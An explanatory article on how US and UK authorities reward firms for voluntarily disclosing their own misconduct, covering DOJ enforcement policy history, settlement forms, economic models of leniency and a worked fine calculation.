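# Self-disclosure and cooperation credit: how the law pays firms to report their own wrongdoing

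## What is corporate self-reporting, and what can an authority offer in return?

Corporate self-reporting, also called voluntary self-disclosure, is when a firm tells an authority about its own misconduct before it has to and before the authority knows. Prosecutors and regulators in the United States and the United Kingdom encourage it by offering lighter treatment, which can include not prosecuting. They also give cooperation credit, meaning a lighter charge, penalty or form of settlement, to a firm that helps their investigation, whether or not it self-reported.

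In March 2022 the US Justice Department (2022) declined to prosecute Jardine Lloyd Thompson, a British reinsurance broker that had reported its own wrongdoing. Between 2014 and 2016 an employee and agents of the firm had paid about $10.8 million to an intermediary in Florida, knowing that about $3.2 million of it would be used to bribe Ecuadorian officials for contracts with the state surety company. The firm told prosecutors what it knew about the people involved and parted with the executive and the intermediary. The department declined to prosecute on condition that the firm hand over $29,081,951, its whole profit from the contracts, and keep helping to investigate others. It did not protect any individual from prosecution, and it kept the right to reopen the case.

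### Why prosecutors need the firm

The evidence of a corporate crime is mostly held by the corporation itself. The Justice Department's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, the chapter of its manual that guides federal prosecutors in charging firms, lists the obstacles to investigating from outside. Managers share authority, so it is hard to tell who approved what. Records and staff may be in several countries, and people who knew what happened may have changed jobs or left. Some offences would never be discovered without a report, and the department says that uncovering such cases is one purpose of its disclosure policies.

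Under US federal law, a firm is criminally liable for the acts of its directors, officers, employees and agents if they acted within the scope of their duties and meant, at least in part, to benefit the firm. The firm is liable even if its own rules prohibited the conduct.

Prosecutors have wide latitude over whether to charge a firm and with what, so they can offer leniency in return for self-reporting. But the department's principles create no rights that a firm can enforce in court, and prosecutors may charge even a firm that has cooperated fully if the crime was grave enough. Except in cartel cases and extraordinary circumstances, they also may not shield individuals as part of a settlement with the company. The executives who decide whether the firm reports may therefore put themselves at legal risk by reporting.

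### Reporting, cooperating and remediating

Prosecutors reward a firm for reporting its misconduct, for cooperating with the investigation and for remediation, the repair that follows misconduct. The Justice Department treats these separately. A firm can report itself and then be slow to cooperate, or cooperate fully despite having said nothing until investigators arrived.

A report counts as voluntary only if the firm makes it promptly, without a prior duty to do so, and before a government investigation or public exposure is imminent. The firm can report before it knows all the facts. Robert Bosch, the German engineering group, reported unlicensed exports to the authorities while its internal investigation was still running.

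Cooperation takes longer and requires more effort than self-disclosure. The firm starts with no credit and has to earn it. It must identify everyone involved, however senior, and tie each fact to a source, since a general narrative is less useful to investigators. Prosecutors also expect it to preserve and produce documents, including those held abroad, to make employees available for interview, and sometimes to postpone its own interviews so they do not interfere with the government's. A firm that chooses not to find out who was responsible gets no credit.

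Remediation covers discipline, compensation for victims and better controls. At Bosch, investigators found that the trade compliance staff were not equipped to advise on the export rule in question, and the company added 66 people to that department. Prosecutors may also consider whether a firm docked the pay of those at fault. A firm cannot avoid prosecution merely by paying compensation.

Of these, only reporting has a deadline that the firm cannot know in advance. A company can start cooperating and repairing the damage on the day a subpoena arrives, but by then it is too late to come forward.

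### The ladder of outcomes

The most lenient outcome is a declination, a decision not to charge a firm that prosecutors could have charged. The firm may still have to give up its profit from the misconduct, which is called disgorgement and is separate from any fine. Other agencies may also penalise it. Between September 2020 and September 2024, two Bosch subsidiaries outside the United States sold more than $70 million of sensors and software to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, without the licences that US export rules required. The Justice Department (2026) declined to prosecute in June 2026, on condition that Bosch disgorge $11,430,098. One of its reasons was that the Commerce Department's export bureau was to impose a civil penalty of about $36 million for the same sales. Prosecutors let Bosch count $7.8 million of its payments to the bureau towards the disgorgement.

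Bosch maintained that its staff had made mistakes and had not broken the rules wilfully. The criminal offence requires wilfulness, so if Bosch was right, prosecutors gave up a case that they might have lost. A declination is worth more to a firm when the case against it is strong, but outsiders can seldom judge that strength from a published letter.

A non-prosecution agreement (NPA) is a contract in which prosecutors agree not to charge a firm as long as it keeps its promises. Extreme Networks, which sells networking equipment, signed one in October 2026 over sales to a Russian weapons manufacturer. It did not get a declination because it reported itself only when press coverage was imminent, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026). It agreed to pay about $975,722, half as a criminal fine and half as forfeiture.

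A deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) is one step more severe. Prosecutors file a charge, suspend it, and drop it if the firm meets the agreed terms. In the UK, a judge must approve the deal. H.W. Wood, another British reinsurance broker in the Ecuadorian affair, accepted a three-year DPA and promised yearly reports on its compliance programme, as Melendez recounts. The applicable fine was $22.5 million, but prosecutors cut it to $508,000 because the firm could not afford it. Jardine Lloyd Thompson, which faced no charge, gave up more than fifty times as much money, so payments do not always rise with the legal severity of the outcome.

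A firm that signs either kind of agreement normally accepts a statement of facts about its crime, which the department publishes. If the firm seriously breaches the agreement, prosecutors can pursue the original case. They are also reluctant to grant the same company a second agreement.

An NPA, a DPA or a guilty plea can be more burdensome if it comes with an independent compliance monitor, who checks whether the firm is fixing its controls. The Justice Department has its prosecutors weigh the benefit of a monitor against the cost and the disruption to the business. They will not require a monitor if the firm has reported itself, cooperated and shown that its compliance programme is tested and effective.

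A guilty plea brings a conviction. Prosecutors generally ask the firm to admit the most serious offence they can readily prove, and the sentence may include a fine, restitution and probation. For a company that depends on public money, the worst consequence may be separate from the sentence, because government agencies can suspend or exclude it from public contracts and from federally funded programmes such as health care. The agencies make that decision, and prosecutors are not allowed to bargain it away when the crime was fraud against the government. A charge alone can raise this threat, which gives such a company a reason to care more about the form of the settlement than the size of the fine.

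A firm that goes to trial may be acquitted, but it has no agreed limit on the penalty if it loses. A conviction also harms employees, pensioners and investors who had no part in the crime. The department therefore defends NPAs and DPAs as a middle course between letting a guilty firm off and harming people who did nothing wrong.

Prosecutors announce few corporate resolutions short of trial each year. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* counts 74 announced declinations, NPAs, DPAs and corporate guilty pleas in 2025, compared with 104 in 2024 and 83 in 2023. The count excludes cases that prosecutors closed without an announcement.

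### From the 1970s to the written policies

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, tried a version of this bargain in the 1970s. Large American companies had been making questionable payments abroad. Bribing foreign officials was not yet a crime under US law, as the SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform* notes, so the SEC was concerned with what companies had kept from their shareholders. In 1976, an SEC commissioner dated the effort to January 1974. Corporate Compliance Insights dates the announcement of a voluntary disclosure programme to 14 January 1976.

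A company that joined the programme investigated itself, accepted tighter controls and usually escaped prosecution. According to JD Supra's *The Origins of the FCPA*, the board issued a policy statement, typically declaring that the payments had stopped, and backed it with internal controls. The company then filed a final report with the SEC detailing the transactions, generally on Form 8-K, the public form listed companies use to announce important events.

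By the time the SEC reported to the Senate in May 1976, 95 companies had revealed improper payments and the cases had led to 14 injunctions, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The figure of 95 overstates how many companies the programme itself persuaded to come forward, since the SEC was already scrutinising thirty companies and some of the 95 presumably disclosed because investigators were pursuing them. Congress then went further than disclosure by making foreign bribery a crime in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which President Carter signed on 19 December 1977. Jardine Lloyd Thompson had to answer under this Act for its payments in Ecuador.

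The next reward came at sentencing. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Chapter 8* (1991), the sentencing guidelines for organisations, gives judges a culpability score for each convicted firm and lowers the punishment for firms that report themselves, cooperate or accept responsibility. Few convicted firms earned credit for reporting themselves. In 2005 the Commission recorded none among 20 organisations, though 11 had cooperated. In 2008 it recorded one among 95, while 56 had cooperated. These figures don't show how many firms came forward, because they leave out any company that reported itself and avoided conviction.

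A smaller fine does little for a company that mainly fears conviction. In 1999 Eric Holder, then Deputy Attorney General, told federal prosecutors to consider voluntary disclosure when deciding whether to charge a firm, but only as one factor among several and with no particular result attached. Since 2016 the Justice Department has set out the result in advance. It began that year with a pilot programme for foreign bribery cases, which it turned into the Corporate Enforcement Policy (CEP) in November 2017. The CEP sets out what a firm earns by reporting, cooperating and remediating. In March 2026 the department extended it to all corporate criminal cases except certain antitrust violations, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026).

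Later officials can still revise written terms. In 2015 the department began requiring firms to name every individual involved in the misconduct to receive credit. In 2018 it relaxed this to those substantially involved, and in 2021 it went back to the stricter rule. A company that began an internal investigation under one version could easily have finished it under another.

### When a firm has no choice

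US law usually does not require a firm to report its own crime. *The Practitioner's Guide to Global Investigations* (Global Investigations Review, 2023) states this as the general position, in a chapter by lawyers at Gibson Dunn, which represented Jardine Lloyd Thompson. Most exceptions come from statutes about particular kinds of business.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to disclose information with a material financial effect in their periodic reports. This duty does not cover offences without such an effect. Banks and other financial institutions must report certain suspicious transactions and, in some circumstances, actual or suspected money laundering. Government contractors must give timely notice of violations of federal criminal law, or of overpayments, in connection with most federal contracts. All 50 states require companies to disclose data breaches involving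 personal information. A firm already under a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) has often promised to report any further violation, and healthcare companies make similar promises in settlements with the government. Private contracts can also lead to disclosure indirectly, when a subcontractor must tell its customer about a problem and the customer must then tell a regulator.

A company under one of these duties may be unable to earn the largest reward, because the Justice Department does not count a disclosure as voluntary if the firm was already obliged to make it. The company can still earn credit for cooperating. Where the duty arises in another country, Global Investigations Review advises firms to consider a voluntary report in the United States as well, since the foreign authority is likely to pass the information on.

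## When is it in a firm's interest to report itself?

A firm that has no duty to report its misconduct can compare the cost of reporting with the cost of silence. If it reports, it pays something for certain. If it stays silent, it pays nothing unless the authority finds out by other means. The chance of that happening is the detection probability, and the expected cost of silence is this probability multiplied by what the firm would then lose. A firm that cares only about money should report when:

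cost of reporting < detection probability × loss if the authority finds out

### The reporting threshold

Suppose a company has made $15 million from a contract that its staff won by bribery. If prosecutors find out on their own, the bribe will cost the company $100 million in fines, disgorgement, legal fees and lost business. If the company reports the bribe, prosecutors will decline to charge it, and it will pay $15 million in disgorgement and $10 million for its internal investigation and follow-on costs such as lawsuits, or $25 million in all.

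If reporting costs a company $25 million and being caught after staying silent costs it $100 million, the better choice depends on the chance of detection. Silence costs $20 million on average when that chance is 20% and $30 million when it is 30%, so reporting is cheaper only in the second case. The company breaks even at 25%, which is the cost of reporting divided by the loss if the authority finds out.

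Other firms would have different thresholds. A supplier that would lose its government contracts might lose $500 million instead of $100 million, and its threshold would be only 5%. A company worth $40 million cannot lose more than that, so its threshold is 62.5%. If a firm facing a $100 million loss expects any discovery to come five years from now, that loss is worth about $68 million today at 8% interest, and its threshold rises from 25% to 37%.

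The detection probability is harder to estimate, and it changes once the firm knows what happened. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997), a study of how the law should make firms liable for their employees' offences, separates the chance that the government discovers an offence from the chance that it discovers one the firm already knows about. An internal investigation leaves records that prosecutors can subpoena, and a US company cannot withhold them by claiming a right against self-incrimination. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the government finds 20% of offences at a firm that does not police its staff, but 80% of those that the firm has itself detected. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why a firm that would probably have escaped notice may be likely to be caught once its lawyers have written up the facts. The probability rises further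 if employees could earn a reward for tipping off the authorities, or if co-conspirators might confess first.

### What should an authority charge a firm that confesses?

The authority controls much of the cost of reporting, so it has to decide how much leniency to give. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, proposed charging an offender who confesses what they would pay on average if they stayed silent, or slightly less.

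Their model starts without confessions. People would gain different amounts from a harmful act. The authority inspects a fraction of the population at random, pays for each inspection, and fines the offenders it finds. A person offends if the gain is larger than the expected fine. The authority then lets offenders confess and pay a fixed charge straight away. If it sets the charge equal to the expected fine, offending costs the same on average as before, so the same people offend. But they now confess, so the authority no longer has to inspect them.

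Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms break the law, the fine is $100 million, and each firm has a 25% chance of being inspected. Without confessions, the authority carries out 250 inspections and collects $5 billion on average. If it charges only $25 million to firms that confess, all 200 offenders confess and pay the same $5 billion in total. The authority then inspects a quarter of the remaining 800 firms, which takes 200 inspections instead of 250. It must still inspect firms that don't confess at the old rate, because the risk of inspection makes offenders confess.

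Confession has a further advantage for anyone who dislikes risk, because it replaces a small chance of a very large fine with a known payment. A cautious firm will pay slightly more than the expected fine for that certainty, so the authority can charge it slightly more and the firm will still confess.

The economist Arun Malik had independently reached a similar result in *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution* (1993), which deals with pollution that varies partly by chance. In his model, self-reporting lets a regulator achieve the same level of compliance at a lower cost.

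How much the authority saves from self-reporting depends on what it would otherwise spend on enforcement. It has to process every confession and collect every payment, whereas without confessions it handles only the offenders it catches. At an inspection rate of 25%, Kaplow and Shavell's formula gives a net saving only if an inspection costs more than three times as much as processing a case. This is why nobody asks drivers to report their own illegal left turns. An officer would still have to stay at the junction to watch everyone else, so the confessions would save very little police time. Confessions save far more in corporate bribery cases, which are very hard to investigate from outside.

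Self-reporting can also lead to earlier repairs. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes 1999) added clean-up to the model, with environmental law in mind. A polluter that reports always cleans up, while one that stays silent does so only if the authority catches it. An authority may therefore have good reason to encourage reports of a continuing leak even if they save it no inspections. But having to make repairs also makes reporting less attractive to the firm. If the company in the example had to spend another $5 million on repairs after reporting, and the $100 million already included that expense, its threshold would rise from 25% to 30%.

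Kaplow and Shavell's rule also implies that leniency should shrink as the evidence grows. If the chance of catching an offender is 25%, the fine should be reduced by 75%. If investigators already have enough evidence to raise that chance to 80%, the reduction should be only 20%. The relevant chance is that the authority will both find the offence and prove it. Suppose investigators would discover the company's bribe 30% of the time but fail to prove it in one in five of those cases. The effective probability is then 24%, just below the threshold, so the company stays silent.

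In 1994, Kaplow and Shavell thought that the penalty reductions offered in practice were often too small to bring many offenders forward. They also noted that some people do not report because they underestimate the risk or do not know that they have broken a rule. For example, a firm may not realise that a chemical it uses is on a list of toxic substances.

### Does leniency make offending cheaper?

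The obvious objection to leniency is that a firm can take it into account before it breaks the law. If confessing costs less than the expected penalty for silence, a firm that plans to confess can expect to lose less money by offending.

Disgorgement takes a firm's whole profit from the wrongdoing, and the firm also pays for an investigation, so it would lose money by offending with a plan to report itself. But a firm can offend, wait to see whether investigators are getting close, and confess only if they are.

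In the earlier example, the bribe would earn $15 million. If the company puts the probability of detection at 20% when deciding whether to pay, its expected loss is $20 million and the bribe is not worth it. Now suppose the company will later learn which of two equally likely situations it is in. Either investigators have no interest in its industry and the risk is close to zero, or they are looking at its competitors and the risk is 40%. It can stay silent in the first case and report for $25 million in the second. Its average cost falls to about $12.5 million, and the bribe becomes profitable.

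Leniency encouraged the crime here because the reward was the same however close the investigators were. Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule, a company facing a 40% risk should pay $40 million in total, which means adding a $15 million fine to the disgorgement and other costs. The average cost then returns to $20 million, which deters the company again. The problem does not arise in their own model, because the risk is fixed and the offender knows it from the start. Real policies come closer to the model if they deny the full reward to a company that reports when an investigation is imminent. This only partly solves the problem, since a company may sense danger long before prosecutors would regard their investigation as imminent.

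The reply to the objection therefore depends on two demanding conditions. The authority must be able to estimate the risk of detection each firm faced and adjust the reward to it. It must also look as hard as before for offenders that don't report themselves. If it cuts its investigative staff because firms are confessing, the probability of detection falls, and firms have less reason to confess or to obey the law in the first place.

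Leniency can also strengthen deterrence within the firm. Once an employee has paid a bribe, reporting it cannot prevent it and only adds to the company's liability, so a company with nothing to gain from reporting will probably keep quiet. Employees can work this out, and Arlen and Kraakman argue that they will then disbelieve any threat to report them. The threat becomes believable if firms that report pay much less than firms that hide an offence.

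A firm must also find misconduct before it can report it, and a fixed penalty can discourage it from looking. In Arlen and Kraakman's example, five employees commit an offence if the firm does not monitor them, and the government has a one in five chance of detecting each offence, so the firm expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees offend, but the chance of detection rises to one in two, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines as well as the cost of monitoring. Raising the fine does not help, because it increases the extra amount the firm expects to pay if it monitors.

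They propose two levels of penalty. A firm that monitors its staff, investigates and reports what it finds would still pay the harm it caused divided by the detection probability. A firm that neglects any of these duties would pay more. If the harm is $10 million and the detection probability is one in two, the firm that did everything right would pay $20 million. Since the government would find 80% of the offences that the firm had detected and hidden, the higher penalty would have to be at least $25 million to make reporting worthwhile. To make monitoring worthwhile too, it would have to be at least $30 million plus the cost of monitoring.

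By this standard, a declination with disgorgement is often too generous. Disgorgement is based on the firm's gain, which may be much less than the harm it did to others, and it isn't increased to account for offences that go undetected. Penalties from other agencies and damage to the firm's reputation can make up some of the difference. The formula is also hard to apply, as Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge. A court would have to estimate how likely the authority was to discover an offence that it had already discovered, and hindsight would tend to make that estimate too high.

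They also reject going further and paying firms to report. A company that could earn money by turning in its own employees might encourage them to break the law, then profit from both the offence and the report.

### Shareholders pay but managers decide

So far this section has treated the firm as one person weighing up its own money, but in a large company executives and directors decide whether to report while shareholders bear the fine. The executives and directors may have committed the offence themselves or failed to stop it.

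Suppose the executive who approved the bribe decides whether to report it. The executive owns 1% of the company and will lose $2 million in salary, legal fees and future work if the bribe comes to light by any route. At a detection probability of 30%, reporting saves the company $5 million on average, of which the executive's share is $50,000. But reporting also raises the executive's chance of losing the $2 million from 30% to 100%, which adds $1.4 million to the expected loss. The executive will therefore stay silent, though the shareholders would prefer to report. Reporting benefits the executive only if the detection probability is above 75%, three times the company's threshold.

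Treating the company more leniently does little to change this. If prosecutors made reporting free for the company, the executive's threshold would fall only from 75% to about 67%. The risk of prison would widen the gap again, because the company's settlement does not normally cover its executives.

A manager who took no part in the offence has different reasons to hesitate. Reporting brings immediate cost and public embarrassment, while the penalty for silence may come years later, after the manager has retired or moved to another company. But a chief executive who joined after the misconduct may find it easy to report a predecessor's crimes. Arlen and Kraakman suggest that innocent managers whose pay depends on profits will have reason to report if the company faces a much higher penalty for hiding an offence.

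Arlen and Kraakman assume that a firm maximises its profits, and they discuss managers who do not serve the shareholders mainly in footnotes. They think that managers care enough about profits for the results to hold roughly, and that the conflict between managers and shareholders makes every form of corporate liability less effective without changing which form is best. This position is reasonable for designing penalties, but much weaker for predicting whether a particular board will report, because that can depend on the personal risk to two or three people.

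In small firms, the people who decide whether to report are more likely to bear the fine themselves, because the owners often run the business. According to one study, more than 95% of the firms convicted in US federal courts between 1984 and 1988 had a small group of controlling owners. But the personal risk is also greater in such firms, because an owner who paid a bribe may face prison, which no reduction in the company's fine can offset.

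Arlen and Kraakman suggest influencing managers directly, by penalising supervisors who fail in their duties or rewarding employees who report. Buell, a law professor at Duke University, stresses how much power managers have within firms. He thinks getting their incentives right is both more important and more difficult when they did not commit the offence themselves. A company can also let directors who had no part in the matter decide whether to report it. This works only if those directors hear about the offence, and the people best placed to tell them may be the ones who committed it.

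### Uncertain rewards and private lawsuits

The calculation so far has assumed that the company knows what it will get for reporting, but prosecutors decide only afterwards whether it has met their conditions. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they reject its claim, perhaps because they think it reported too late, and that it then pays $60 million instead of $25 million. The expected cost of reporting becomes $32 million, and the threshold rises from 25% to 32%. If the chance of rejection is 50%, the threshold is 42.5%. A cautious firm will be even more reluctant to report, because it loses the certainty that made reporting attractive.

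Partial rewards reduce this risk. If a company whose claim failed paid $40 million instead of $60 million, a 20% chance of rejection would raise the threshold only to 28%. Arlen and Kraakman favour partial rewards when firms doubt that they will qualify for the full reduction. Under an all-or-nothing scheme, a company that expects to fail one condition has little reason to meet the others. The non-prosecution agreement with Extreme Networks is a partial reward.

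Prosecutors also cannot waive other people's claims. Customers, competitors and shareholders may sue over the same conduct, and they may first learn of it from the company's report. The risk is greatest in the United States. Cox (1997), in *Private Litigation and the Deterrence of Corporate Misconduct*, describes how American law encourages private suits by letting many claimants combine their cases in a class action. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings also take on much of the financial risk.

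Lawsuits raise the probability of discovery at which reporting becomes worthwhile, even if the company would face the same lawsuits after being caught. Suppose they cost $20 million more than the company had allowed for. Reporting now costs $45 million for certain, while staying silent costs $120 million if investigators discover the bribe. The threshold rises from 25% to 37.5%. To return it to 25%, prosecutors would have to cut the cost of reporting by $15 million, which in this example means letting the company keep its entire profit from the bribe.

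## What does the US Justice Department promise a firm that reports itself?

Under the Justice Department's Corporate Enforcement Policy (CEP), last rewritten on 10 March 2026, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily reports its misconduct, cooperates fully and remediates in good time, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as very serious harm or a recent conviction. The department took ten years to commit itself this far, and it still requires the company to hand over its profit from the misconduct and compensate any victims. It also publishes the declination.

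### From the Pilot Program to a single policy

For decades after Congress made foreign bribery a crime, companies reported it informally and prosecutors decided case by case what a report was worth, according to the law firm White & Case (2026). In April 2016 the department's Fraud Section, which prosecutes foreign bribery, began a one-year Pilot Program that set specific rewards. A company that reported a bribe, cooperated, remediated and gave up its profit could get up to 50% off the bottom of the fine range in the federal sentencing guidelines, and prosecutors would consider not charging it. A company that cooperated without having reported itself could get at most 25% off. The department hoped that more reports would help it prosecute the individuals who paid the bribes. It also added ten prosecutors to its foreign bribery unit, which made staying silent riskier.

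Under the pilot, a company knew only that prosecutors would consider a declination. In November 2017 Rod Rosenstein, then Deputy Attorney General, announced the first version of the CEP, which created a presumption of declination. Prosecutors would normally not charge a company suspected of foreign bribery if it met the conditions, unless there were aggravating circumstances. Rosenstein justified the stronger offer by citing the pilot, during which the unit received 30 voluntary disclosures in 18 months, compared with 18 in the previous 18 months.

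The presumption could hold even in serious cases. In February 2019 prosecutors declined to charge Cognizant, an IT services company in New Jersey, although they accused its former president and its former chief legal officer of authorising a bribe of about $2 million for a building permit in India. Involvement by senior executives counted against a company, but Cognizant had come forward within two weeks of its board learning of the bribe, and it gave up about $19 million it had saved through the scheme.

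The Criminal Division, which includes the Fraud Section, extended the policy to its other corporate cases in 2018. In September 2022 the Deputy Attorney General, Lisa Monaco, told every office that prosecutes corporate crime to publish a disclosure policy if it did not have one. Some offices offered less than others. A company that reported a bribe to the Criminal Division could presume a declination, but a company that reported illegal exports to the National Security Division could presume only a non-prosecution agreement (NPA).

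In January 2023 the Criminal Division raised its discounts. A company that reported itself but still faced charges could now get 50% to 75% off its fine, and one that only cooperated could get up to 50%. Prosecutors could also decline a case with aggravating circumstances if the company had reported immediately, had an effective compliance programme when the misconduct occurred, and had cooperated to an extraordinary degree. Monaco wanted companies to be able to predict the outcome of reporting themselves. In *DOJ's Criminal Division Sweetens the Pot for Companies* (2023), Covington welcomed the larger incentives but pointed out that prosecutors kept considerable discretion.

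In October 2023 Monaco announced a safe harbour for acquisitions, which the general policy had handled badly. A company that buys another business may discover after the sale closes that the business has committed a crime. If buyers feared prosecution for what they found, they might avoid badly run businesses that they could have cleaned up. Under the safe harbour, a buyer that reports the misconduct within six months of closing and remedies it within a year can presume a declination, even if the seller's executives were deeply involved.

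White Deer Management, a private equity firm in Texas, received the first declination under the safe harbour in June 2025. It had bought Unicat, a maker of industrial catalysts, and found that Unicat had been selling to customers in Iran and other countries under US sanctions. Unicat itself signed a non-prosecution agreement under which it forfeited about $3.3 million.

In May 2025 the Criminal Division replaced the presumption with a commitment that prosecutors "will decline" to prosecute a company that meets all the conditions, if there are no aggravating circumstances. The change was partly one of wording, because prosecutors had already needed aggravating circumstances to rebut the presumption. But the new text was shorter, came with a flow chart, and dropped the special tests for companies with aggravating circumstances. Prosecutors now weigh how bad those circumstances are against the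 company's cooperation and remediation. The new text also set fixed terms for near-miss disclosures, which are made in good faith but fail the test for voluntary self-disclosure.

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan went further on 24 February 2026. Under their programme for financial crimes, a company that reported fraud could receive a conditional letter of declination within two or three weeks. The department announced its new CEP 14 days later. It replaced all the separate policies and covers every federal prosecutor's office and all corporate crimes except antitrust violations, for which the Antitrust Division has run its own leniency programme since the early 1990s. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) concluded that the Manhattan programme appeared to be among the policies replaced, and that it was unclear whether prosecutors there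 could still send early letters.

### What counts as voluntary and prompt?

The 2026 policy repeats the Criminal Division's text of May 2025 almost word for word, with a few changes that WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) sets side by side. A report must still be prompt, made without a prior duty, and ahead of any imminent exposure or investigation. The text fills in the details:

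- The company must report to one of the department's criminal offices. A good-faith report to the wrong office in the department still counts, but a report made only to a regulator, a state authority or a civil enforcement agency usually does not.
- The department must not already know about the misconduct.
- Only a prior duty to tell the department itself disqualifies a report. On this wording, a duty to tell some other agency does not.
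- The company must prove that it reported within a reasonably prompt time after becoming aware of the misconduct.

The department has not defined "reasonably prompt" in days, except when an employee reports to both the company and the government. The company then has at most 120 days to come forward.

A company can control how quickly it reports but cannot find out what the department already knows. A bank, a competitor or a former employee may have told prosecutors about the wrongdoing months earlier.

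Extreme Networks reported itself too late to meet the requirement that a firm come forward before exposure is imminent. A whistleblower told the company in April 2022 about sales by its Russian subsidiary, and the company investigated with outside lawyers. It reopened the inquiry after receiving more allegations several months later. That second investigation was still running in October 2022, when a journalist contacted the company with evidence that the staff in Russia might have broken the law deliberately. The company told prosecutors a few days before the article appeared. Prosecutors still gave it credit for investigating in good faith.

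The Treasury Department's sanctions office treated the same disclosure as voluntary, as Diaz Trade Law's *DOJ's First "Near-Miss" NPA* (2026) points out. The office applies its own guidelines, so a company that qualifies with one agency can't assume it will qualify with another.

### What counts as cooperation and remediation?

Full cooperation includes giving prosecutors facts they haven't asked for. If the company knows of evidence held by someone else, such as a supplier or a former agent, it must tell prosecutors where to look. It must also update them as its investigation goes on and translate foreign-language documents on request. Extreme Networks, for example, produced nearly 400,000 documents and agreed to suspend the time limit for prosecution.

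Data protection rules in another country can forbid a company to send records held there to American prosecutors. The company then has to prove that such a rule applies and suggest a lawful way of getting the evidence. If another law requires it to do something that could interfere with the department's investigation, the 2026 text requires it to warn prosecutors in advance. The company does not have to waive attorney-client privilege.

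The 2026 version makes more allowance for small companies. Under the previous version, a company that could not afford to cooperate more fully had to prove it. Prosecutors must now consider every company's size, sophistication and financial condition when they judge its cooperation.

To remediate, a company must first work out why the misconduct happened and correct the cause. It must discipline both the employees responsible and the managers who should have supervised them. It must also keep proper business records, which includes controlling the use of messaging apps that delete messages automatically. Its compliance programme has to be effective, and prosecutors look at whether the compliance staff have enough money, experience and access to the board, and whether anyone tests the controls. Their expectations depend on the company's size and the risks in its business.

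### What can cost a company its declination?

A company can do all of this and still not qualify because of the wrongdoing itself. Prosecutors consider how serious and egregious the offence was, how widespread it was within the company, how much harm it caused and whether the company has offended before. They have no numerical threshold for when an offence is too serious or too widespread.

The rule on earlier offences became stricter in 2026. Previously, a conviction or settlement counted against a company only if it was less than five years old and involved similar misconduct. Now, as Cleary Gottlieb reads the new wording, any criminal case within five years counts, and so does an older one if the misconduct was similar. The change is more likely to affect a large bank or drug company with many subsidiaries and a long legal history than a small manufacturer. Prosecutors may still decide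 that an affected company's cooperation and remediation outweigh its record.

### What if a company falls short?

Companies that cooperate and remediate fully, but whose disclosure narrowly fails to qualify (a "near miss"), get the second-best terms. Prosecutors must give them a non-prosecution agreement lasting less than three years, with no independent monitor and a fine 50% to 75% below the bottom of the guidelines range. The same terms are available to a company that reported properly but whose offence was too serious for a declination. Prosecutors can refuse the agreement if there are several aggravating circumstances or a particularly egregious one.

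The discount was always 75% in the May 2025 version, but the 2026 version lets prosecutors choose the amount, which makes it less predictable and possibly smaller.

For every other company, prosecutors decide what form the settlement takes, how long it lasts and whether to impose a monitor. They can reduce the fine by at most 50%, and they normally calculate the reduction from the bottom of the fine range if the company cooperated and remediated fully.

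### A worked example

The sentencing guidelines calculate the range from a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: the company's gain, the loss it caused, and a figure from a table based on the seriousness of the offence. The base fine is then multiplied by a minimum and a maximum multiplier, which depend on a culpability score that rises with such things as the involvement of senior managers. The multipliers are 1.6 and 3.2 at a score of 8, and 1.2 and 2.4 at a score of 6. A company takes five points off its score if it reports promptly, cooperates and accepts responsibility, and two if it only cooperates and accepts responsibility.

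Suppose a company has made an illegal profit of $40 million, its base fine is $50 million, and its score is 8 before any credit for reporting or cooperating. If it does neither, the fine range is $80 million to $160 million. If it cooperates after investigators arrive, its score falls to 6 and the range is $60 million to $120 million. The range is the same if it reports itself too late, because a report made under an imminent threat of exposure does not earn the five points. The department then applies its own discounts.

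| What the company does | Guidelines range | Fine after discount | Fine plus $40m profit | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports in time, cooperates and remediates | Not used | None | $40m | Declination |
| Reports too late but in good faith, cooperates and remediates | $60m–$120m | $15m–$30m | $55m–$70m | NPA |
| Does not report, but cooperates and remediates fully | $60m–$120m | $30m–$60m | $70m–$100m | Prosecutors choose |
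| Does neither | $80m–$160m | $80m–$160m | $120m–$200m | Guilty plea or trial |

A company that reported in time but lost its declination because of aggravating circumstances would do better than the company that reported late. Its score would fall by five points to 3, its range would be $30 million to $60 million, and its fine would be $7.5 million to $15 million.

The law may also limit the highest fines. The maximum for a single offence is usually twice the gain or twice the loss, whichever is larger. If the gain was $40 million and nobody lost more than that, a company would pay at most $80 million for each offence. Ballard Spahr's *DOJ Announces First 'Near Miss' Non-Prosecution Agreement Under Its Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) reports that Extreme Networks' fine was half the statutory maximum, so the limit evidently mattered in that case.

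Reporting late can save a company very little money. With a 50% discount, the late reporter in the example pays $30 million, the same as the most cooperative company that did not report. The late reporter does get an NPA and avoid a monitor, which may matter more to it than the fine. Under the 2025 rules, however, it would have paid only $15 million.

The generous treatment of late cooperation weakens the case for reporting early. In the example, reporting in time costs the company $40 million. Staying silent and then cooperating costs $70 million to $100 million if investigators discover the offence. On these figures alone, silence is cheaper on average unless the chance of detection exceeds a threshold between 40% and 57%, depending on the penalty. For a company that would refuse to cooperate, the threshold is at most 33%. Lost contracts or the risk of a conviction would strengthen the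 case for reporting early.

### The pause in foreign bribery cases

In 2025 the department made its offer more generous while reducing the threat of enforcement. On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to open no new investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act for 180 days, with exceptions, and to review the existing ones. He argued that the way the law was enforced put American companies at a disadvantage abroad.

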